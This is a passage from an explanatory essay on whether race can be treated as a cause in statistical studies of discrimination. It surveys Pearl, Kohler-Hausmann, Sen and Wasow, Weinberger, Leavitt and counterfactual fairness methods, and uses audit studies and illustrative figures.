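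They answer that researchers care about Clara only for what they can learn from her case about Catholicism in general. A causal diagram is supposed to represent general relations, and papal infallibility remains a Catholic doctrine whatever Clara thinks of it. Comparing her with an observant Catholic therefore does not separate the effect of Catholicism from the effect of the doctrine.

This is a good reason to be careful about what we call the effect, but it does not rule out general results. A researcher can average many individual changes, each made in society as it is, to learn how employers there treat applicants. Economists do something similar when they estimate how much a degree adds to one person's pay. Their estimate can be right even if that amount would shrink once everybody had a degree.

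In the hiring example, the 10-point direct effect correctly describes how employers behave today, but it is a doubtful basis for predicting callbacks after schooling has changed for everyone. A government needs that prediction to know how far better schools would close the gap. A court deciding whether an employer discriminated last year does not need it.

### Pearl's reply to Cartwright and Heckman

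Other critics had attacked modularity before. In a 2007 book, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright compared most systems that scientists study to a toaster or a carburettor. Several of the equations for gas flow in a carburettor depend on the shape of the same chamber, so an engineer cannot change one equation without changing others. Heckman also warned that shutting down one equation might change the parameters of the rest.

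Pearl (2007), in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, replied that an intervention overrules an equation without changing its parameters. Someone who catches one of two falling objects does not change the earth's gravity, and the other object keeps falling. Similarly, an engineer could set the flow of gas in the carburettor by fitting a regulator, without reshaping the chamber. Pearl wrote that changing the employer's awareness of the applicant's gender is enough to test the effect of gender on hiring.

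Like Heckman, he held that an effect can be well defined even if nobody can carry out the intervention. He added that researchers can sometimes infer such an effect from experiments that are possible.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond that a social category is unlike a falling object because intervening on it can turn it into something else. They compare this to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, which leaves a hydroxide ion with different properties. Pearl has the better argument when the change is to one job application, because an employer who reads a different name still lives in a society with the same racial categories.

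Pearl's reply is less helpful for changes across a whole society. He grants that defining a quantity in symbols doesn't settle whether it matches any change people could really make. The 28% callback rate in the hiring example is well defined, but it may be a bad forecast.

### Race as a higher-level variable

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) try to keep race as a cause while accepting that names, schooling and neighbourhoods may be part of race. They think the difficulty comes from putting race and its constituents in the same model.

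They explain their solution with a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. A detailed model of its behaviour lists exact shades, such as crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise, while a simpler model lists only red and blue. It makes no sense to ask how being red affects an object's being crimson, because painting an object crimson is one way of making it red. But each model is modular on its own, since someone can change an object's colour without directly changing the bird's pecking.

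A rule called an alignment links the two models by assigning crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The alignment is causally consistent if changing crimson to cyan in the detailed model has the same effect on pecking as changing red to blue in the simpler one, and if the same holds for every other pair of shades.

For race, the detailed model contains a person's appearance, ancestry, name, schooling, work history and so on. The simpler model contains only race and the callback. A theory of what race is must supply the alignment, which assigns each combination of details to a racial category. Intervening on race means changing enough of the details to move a person into another category. On this account, an experimenter who changes "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé measures the effect of race, provided that the theory's alignment and the alignment linking people to their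 résumés are both causally consistent.

This condition is hard to meet. Changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, could also change the race that a résumé suggests. If, to use invented figures, changing the name lowers the callback rate by 10 points and changing the university lowers it by 4, then race has no single effect on callbacks. Mossé and colleagues allow approximate consistency, which requires almost all the ways of changing race to have effects close to their average. They leave open whether any plausible alignment meets even this looser standard across different settings.

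Researchers also have to decide which comparison matters. Mossé and colleagues illustrate this with a 2020 Supreme Court case in which an employer had fired a man for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and concluded that he had suffered sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Building a two-level model requires researchers to state which comparison they chose, but it does not settle which one is right.

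With this construction, a researcher also loses part of what Pearl wanted from the Berkeley example. If schooling is a constituent of race, the two cannot both be variables in the simpler model, so she cannot use that model to separate race's direct effect from its effect through schooling. In the detailed model, she can still change a name while holding schooling fixed, but she has to justify that comparison.

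An alignment may also depend on how names, schooling and other details are distributed in the population. Mossé and colleagues suggest that researchers can often ignore this dependence in small experiments, but not necessarily when they study sweeping policy changes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's doubts about society-wide forecasts therefore remain.

Mossé and colleagues do offer a way to ask what would happen if a category itself were different. In their example, Oona's parents do not let her watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. One can ask what they would do if she were an adult, or if childhood did not involve parental control over what children watch. To answer the second question, a researcher changes the alignment and then works out the effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann had called for diagrams of what constitutes a category, so that people could ask how its meaning would change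 if its parts changed. The Oona example is a good reason to think causal models can help with such questions.

### Letting other attributes change with race

Some causal definitions of fairness do not require everything else to stay equal. Under counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, an algorithm is fair to a person if it would have reached the same decision had her race been different and had everything that depends on race in the model changed too. To apply this definition, a researcher uses the person's data to estimate the background factors particular to her, then changes her race in the model and recalculates her other attributes from the model's equations.

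Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, argue that critics such as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann overlook this feature. They use it to improve situation testing, an older method in which a researcher takes a woman whom a bank has refused a loan, finds the women and the men whose finances most resemble hers, and compares how often the bank refused each group. Alvarez and Ruggieri keep the group of women but choose men who resemble the woman's male counterpart in the causal model. In their example, a woman who earns $35,000 has a male counterpart who earns $50,796. Alvarez and Ruggieri count it as potential discrimination if the bank refuses the women more often than the men, and they calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

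They tested the method on 5,000 simulated loan applicants and on survey records of 21,790 law school applicants. The table gives the number of people each method flagged when the comparison groups had 15 members, before any check for statistical significance.

| Method | Loans, by gender | Law school, by race | Law school, by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situation testing | 55 | 33 | 77 |
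| Counterfactual situation testing | 288 | 256 | 78 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 376 | 231 | 56 |
| Counterfactual situation testing, with the applicant and her counterpart added to the groups | 420 | 286 | 99 |

The version that includes the applicant and her counterpart flags more people than counterfactual fairness because it also covers similar applicants. The groups can differ even when the applicant and her counterpart would receive the same decision.

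A higher count does not mean that a method is more accurate. Alvarez and Ruggieri built a penalty against women's salaries and bank balances into the simulated data. The bank's rule used only salary and balance, so a man and a woman with identical finances always got the same decision. Ordinary situation testing therefore had little to detect, while the new method detected the penalty. For the law school, they invented an admission rule based on grades and test scores, which admitted 2.31% of applicants. Their results show how the methods differ but do not measure how much real banks or law schools discriminate.

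The law determines whether a bank should be held responsible for a penalty that arose elsewhere. Alvarez and Ruggieri designed their method for indirect discrimination under European Union law, which can hold a decision-maker liable even without intent to discriminate.

Their method answers the objection that fairness tests compare people as if race were the only difference between them. It also avoids the doubtful prediction in the hiring example, because it keeps the link between race and schooling. But it still treats race as a separable variable. In the law school model, race has two values, white and non-white. The researchers adjust each non-white applicant's grades and test score by an estimated effect of race but keep her personal background factors the same. Kohler-Hausmann holds that no part of a person's biography is free of race.

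The result also depends on how the researcher constructs the counterpart. In Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019), Jamal has a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. His white counterpart, Greg, could have the same average at the same school, a 3.9 there if the researcher adjusts for the school's racial gap in grades, or a 3.82 at a nearby mostly white school if she adjusts for the national gap. If an employer called back only applicants with at least a 3.85 (a cut-off invented for illustration), the researcher would find discrimination only by comparing Jamal with the Greg who has a 3.9. Both gaps in grades are equally real, so she has to choose among the three Gregs by deciding what would be fair to Jamal.

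## Does treating race as a bundle of sticks solve the problem?

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow agree with Kohler-Hausmann that race is a social construct, but they think this makes its effects easier to study. In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (2016), they describe race as a bundle of elements, such as name, dialect, neighbourhood and skin colour, rather than one fixed characteristic. They argue that researchers can measure the effects of the elements that someone could change. For example, an experimenter can choose the name on a résumé, and a housing authority can move a family to another neighbourhood.

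The bundle is meant to ease both difficulties that statisticians had found in treating race as a cause, because many of its elements can be changed and many take shape after birth. A study of where people live at thirty can adjust for the schooling they finished at eighteen, but a study of race from birth would remove part of the effect by doing so. In their teaching slides, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Wasow and Sen (2025) call these partial solutions. They recommend elements that are closely tied to race but still changeable, and use surnames to show how close the tie can be. About 90% of people called Washington are Black, and 98% of people called Yoder are white.

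### Two kinds of study

In the first of Sen and Wasow's designs, a researcher exposes a decision-maker to a signal of race and measures the response. Audit studies work this way, but the design also covers non-experimental studies. Sen (2012), in *Essays on Causality, Race, and the Law*, used it to examine the American Bar Association's ratings of nominees to the federal courts. The association rated minority nominees lower than white nominees, even among those with similar education, ideology and experience.

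The nominees may still have differed in ways that Sen did not measure. But she found that the ratings did not predict how often higher courts overturned a judge's decisions, which makes the lower ratings harder to defend as a measure of ability. She also found that higher courts overturned Black judges' opinions more often than white judges', even after she adjusted for qualifications, experience and party. Reversals may therefore reflect race too, and so may not be a neutral measure of a judge's ability.

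The second design compares people who share a racial category but differ in one element of race. Wasow and Sen's example is research on skin tone in Latin America and the Caribbean. In Haiti, where most people identify as Black, skin tone explained more of the economic differences than racial categories did. In Guatemala, where the population is more evenly divided between Indigenous and Mestizo people, the categories mattered more.

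A study that recorded only "Black" or "not Black" would have missed most of the pattern in Haiti. But children get both their skin tone and their family's wealth from their parents, so the pattern does not prove that darker skin lowers anyone's income. Wasow and Sen discuss a study that uses tanning, which offers a cleaner comparison because the sun can darken a person's skin without changing her ancestry or schooling.

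### What happens to the other sticks?

Kohler-Hausmann replies to Sen and Wasow in a footnote to the 2019 article that the metaphor works only if the category keeps its causal properties when one of its elements changes. The elements of race may not meet this condition, because changing the name on a résumé can change what the diploma means to an employer, whereas replacing a real stick leaves the others as they were.

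Suppose a landlord invites 40% of callers to a viewing when both their name and their accent suggest that they are white, and 30% when the name, the accent or both suggest that they are Black. Each element lowers the rate by 10 percentage points on its own, but the two together also lower it by only 10, because he infers the caller's race from either one. A researcher therefore couldn't find the effect of race by measuring the effect of each stick separately and adding the results.

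An experimenter who tested all four combinations would discover this, so each experiment remains sound. The problem is describing its result as part of the effect of race. The political scientist Tom Pepinsky raised a related doubt when the proposal was new, in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality* (2014). He endorsed the constructivist move but suspected that researchers were manipulating only the conditions under which people encounter and understand race, not race itself or its sticks.

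The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson face a similar objection. In *On the Causal Interpretation of Race in Regressions Adjusting for Confounding and Mediating Variables* (2014), they accept that no reasonable hypothetical intervention on race itself exists. They ask instead how large the health gap between Black and white people would be if both groups had the same distribution of income, education and other socioeconomic conditions. Governments can change those conditions, so the question does not require a hypothetical change of race.

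However, like the callback forecast for a society with equal schooling, the calculation assumes that the rest of society would stay the same while a large part of racial inequality disappeared. Doctors' attitudes might change too, and the remaining health gap could then be smaller or larger than calculated.

Even if Kohler-Hausmann is right, Sen and Wasow's exposure studies can show that a particular signal changed particular decisions, and their within-group studies can show that skin tone matters among people in the same census category. Neither design can show how much of the total inequality between Black and white people is due to race. Sen and Wasow mostly set that question aside, so her objection limits how they can describe their results more than it undermines the studies.

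### Signals instead of sticks

Weinberger thinks both sides have misdescribed the ordinary résumé experiment. In his view, a name is a signal of race, not a part of it. The way Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names for their study supports him. They used birth records to find names that were disproportionately common among Black children, then surveyed people to find out which race each name suggested. They left out Maurice and Jerome because respondents did not see them as Black names. If a name mattered as an element of Black life, Maurice would have been a good choice, but it was useless for the experiment because employers would not have inferred race from it.

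Weinberger describes the experiment with three variables: the category C, the signal S and the outcome Y. Outside the experiment, S varies with C, so applicants of race c tend to have names of type s, and applicants of race c′ names of type s′. The experimenter changes s to s′ and observes Y, while C stays the same. She chooses s′ because S would probably have had that value if C had been different, whereas in an ordinary intervention she would not care what value S would otherwise have had. She can learn something about race from the result only because names and race are correlated outside the experiment.

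Weinberger compares this to testing whether buyers pay more for a painting because it is authentic. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a dealer could list an original as a forgery and see how much the offers fell. Authenticity is valuable only because a society cares about it, yet being authentic is not the same as having a certificate. Similarly, he argues, race can be a social status without being identical to the marks people use to detect it.

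A researcher who changes a stick changes part of someone's race, and each stick may have its own effect. Changing a signal alters only what other people are told, and a name and a photograph could in principle reveal the same effect. A characteristic can be either a stick or a signal. Skin colour is a stick in the Haitian research but a signal in a photograph attached to a job application.

Weinberger's account also answers part of Kohler-Hausmann's argument about the island of Royals. Dressing a non-Royal in a cape and seeing whether people step aside is a good way to find out whether people on the pavement treat Royals differently, though it will not explain why Royals are privileged or show whether their privileges are unjust. Weinberger adds that the law needs such comparisons, because a court has to be able to tell whether an employer rejected someone because of her race or out of personal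 dislike.

Weinberger accepts that the method has limits, and illustrates them with a play about the first presidential debate of 2016, in which actors of the opposite gender repeated Hillary Clinton's and Donald Trump's words and gestures. Many spectators reacted more negatively to the male Clinton than they had to the real one, and some wondered why he smiled so much. Clinton's gender may still have harmed her, since people may read the same smile differently on a man. The director could have had the actor smile less, but would then have had to adjust every other gesture in a similar way. Weinberger concludes that when the list of signals is endless, the question of what gender caused no longer has a clear meaning.

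That is a large concession to Kohler-Hausmann. A job interview or an argument with a police officer is more like the debate than a résumé, because each side is constantly interpreting the other's tone and behaviour. Weinberger also says his method cannot separate race from class, since the experimenter has to decide what belongs to each before choosing a signal.

### Must everything else be equal?

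Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that Sen and Wasow, like Kohler-Hausmann, wrongly assume that a causal effect of race has to hold all else equal. In his view, this assumption leads Sen and Wasow to study one element at a time instead of the whole category. Kohler-Hausmann keeps the whole category, but the same assumption leads her to give up on defining discrimination as a causal effect. He thinks the potential outcomes framework doesn't need the assumption, because it requires two outcomes for one unit, regardless of how many things differ between the two treatments. For example, a trial can compare two diets that differ in dozens of foods.

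His units are decision-makers facing a particular decision, such as a prosecutor reading one arrest file. He assumes that membership in a racial category depends on a person's actual or presumed descent. Membership is like the string around the bundle, and neighbourhood, language and other features are the sticks. A file can therefore combine either race with any neighbourhood. For example, a white person arrested in a mostly Black neighbourhood may be unusual, but the neighbourhood doesn't change his race.

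Let Y(b, x) be the average charging rate if prosecutors receive files of type x about Black arrestees, and Y(w, x) the rate for files of the same type about white arrestees. Leavitt defines a family of effects, with these two at its extremes:

All-else-equal effect = Σ p(x) × [Y(b, x) − Y(w, x)]

Within-race effect = Σ pb(x) × Y(b, x) − Σ pw(x) × Y(w, x)

The sign Σ means a sum over every type of file. In the first formula, p(x) gives each type the same weight for both races. In the second, pb(x) is the share of Black arrestees whose files are of type x, and pw(x) is the same share for white arrestees.

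The two effects can differ widely. In an invented example, prosecutors charge 60% of the people arrested in one area of a city and 20% of those arrested in another, regardless of race. The first area accounts for 80% of Black arrestees and 10% of white arrestees. The all-else-equal effect is 0, because race makes no difference within either area. The within-race effect is 28 percentage points, because the overall charging rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52% for Black arrestees and 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24% for white arrestees.

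One experiment can estimate both numbers. The researcher randomly assigns files to prosecutors, averages the decisions for each combination of race and area, and applies her chosen weights. Without random assignment, stricter prosecutors might get more of the files about Black arrestees. But race and area can be correlated across the files. Leavitt complains that researchers call both this correlation and non-random assignment "confounding", and so come to believe that they must choose the all-else-equal effect to do good statistics.

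Mixed effects fall between the two extremes, holding some characteristics fixed and letting others vary with race. A study of police force might hold fixed whether a civilian openly carried a weapon, which can affect whether force is lawful, and let clothing and neighbourhood vary. Some research on American health care already does this by comparing Black and white patients in the same state of health without adjusting for income, on the view that illness, but not poverty, justifies different treatment.

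### A campaign speech in two accents

Leavitt tests the distinction on an experiment by Zárate and colleagues, who played a recorded campaign speech to Hispanic adults across the United States. The candidate was either Josh Martin, described as white, or Josué Martínez, described as Latino. One actor recorded every version of the speech. Some versions were entirely in English, and others included two sentences of Spanish in either an American or a native accent. Respondents rated the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined trust, liking, willingness to vote for him and feeling represented by him.

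Leavitt based his weights on the accents of real candidates for the House of Representatives who advertised in Spanish between 2010 and 2018. He left out the English version of the speech.

| | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of Josh Martin | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Average rating of Josué Martínez | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Accents of real Anglo candidates | 96% | 4% |
| Accents of real Hispanic candidates | 17% | 83% |

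The all-else-equal effect of being Hispanic was −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.03), while the within-race effect was 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15). Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters do favour Hispanic candidates, but that they prefer those with the traits Hispanic candidates usually have, including speaking Spanish with a native accent.

The table can also be read more simply: respondents liked the native accent equally in both men, and real Hispanic candidates are more likely to have it. This is a preference for Hispanic candidates if the accent is part of being Hispanic, but the ratings don't show whether it is. All-else-equal comparisons also sometimes detect a preference for the Hispanic candidate, since respondents rated Martínez higher than Martin when the speech was entirely in English.

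Another of Leavitt's findings supports Kohler-Hausmann's objection to the bundle of sticks, because changing one element altered how people interpreted the others. When Martin spoke only English, 8% of respondents thought he was Hispanic, compared with 35% when he used Spanish with a native accent. His name and the description of him as white were the same in both cases.

### Are the 28 points an effect of race?

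Leavitt would say that the 28-point gap can be an effect of race. It is the difference in charging rates when prosecutors receive the usual mix of files about Black arrestees instead of the usual mix about white ones, and anyone who thinks place of arrest is part of what race means in this city has good reason to call that an effect of race. On Sen and Wasow's approach, a researcher would instead report the effect of one stick, place of arrest. Being arrested in the first area raises the chance of a charge by 40 percentage points, and the share of arrestees from that area is 70 points higher among Black people, which yields the same 28 points (0.7 × 40). Weinberger's method would give an effect of zero, because changing the name on a file would not change the charging decision.

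Kohler-Hausmann would not accept zero as proof that race played no part, because she thinks segregation and policing help make race the category it is. But she also denies that race can be isolated as a treatment, so she has no reason to accept 28 as its treatment effect.

Leavitt is right that the 28 points are a causal effect of something, but the difficulty is in calling that something "race". If a clerk deleted every mention of race from the files, prosecutors would make the same decisions and the 28 points would remain. Supporters of a football club based in the first area would also show a "within-club effect", and we would not conclude that prosecutors were responding to football. To treat the two cases differently, we need a theory on which place is part of race but not part of supporting a club. Leavitt leaves that theory to the researcher, so his formula makes Kohler-Hausmann's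 account of race usable in statistics without showing that it is correct.

Leavitt agrees that whether the 28 points are discrimination is a further question that needs a moral or legal answer. Suppose people arrested in the first area had committed more serious offences, and this explained the whole difference in charging. A mixed effect that held seriousness fixed would then be zero, and many people would say the prosecutors had done nothing wrong. If offences were equally serious in both areas, the same mixed effect would be 28 points, and the prosecutors would have to explain why they were harsher in the area where most Black arrestees came from. Kohler-Hausmann would also ask how the police had decided whom to arrest there.

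American courts often insist on the all-else-equal comparison. Kohler-Hausmann describes a New York case, in which she submitted an expert report, about operations that lured people into planning to rob drug dealers. None of the 95 defendants in eighteen such cases was white. The judge refused even to order the government to hand over records of how agents had chosen their targets, partly because the defendants could not point to a white person who had told an informant about robbing drug dealers and been left alone.
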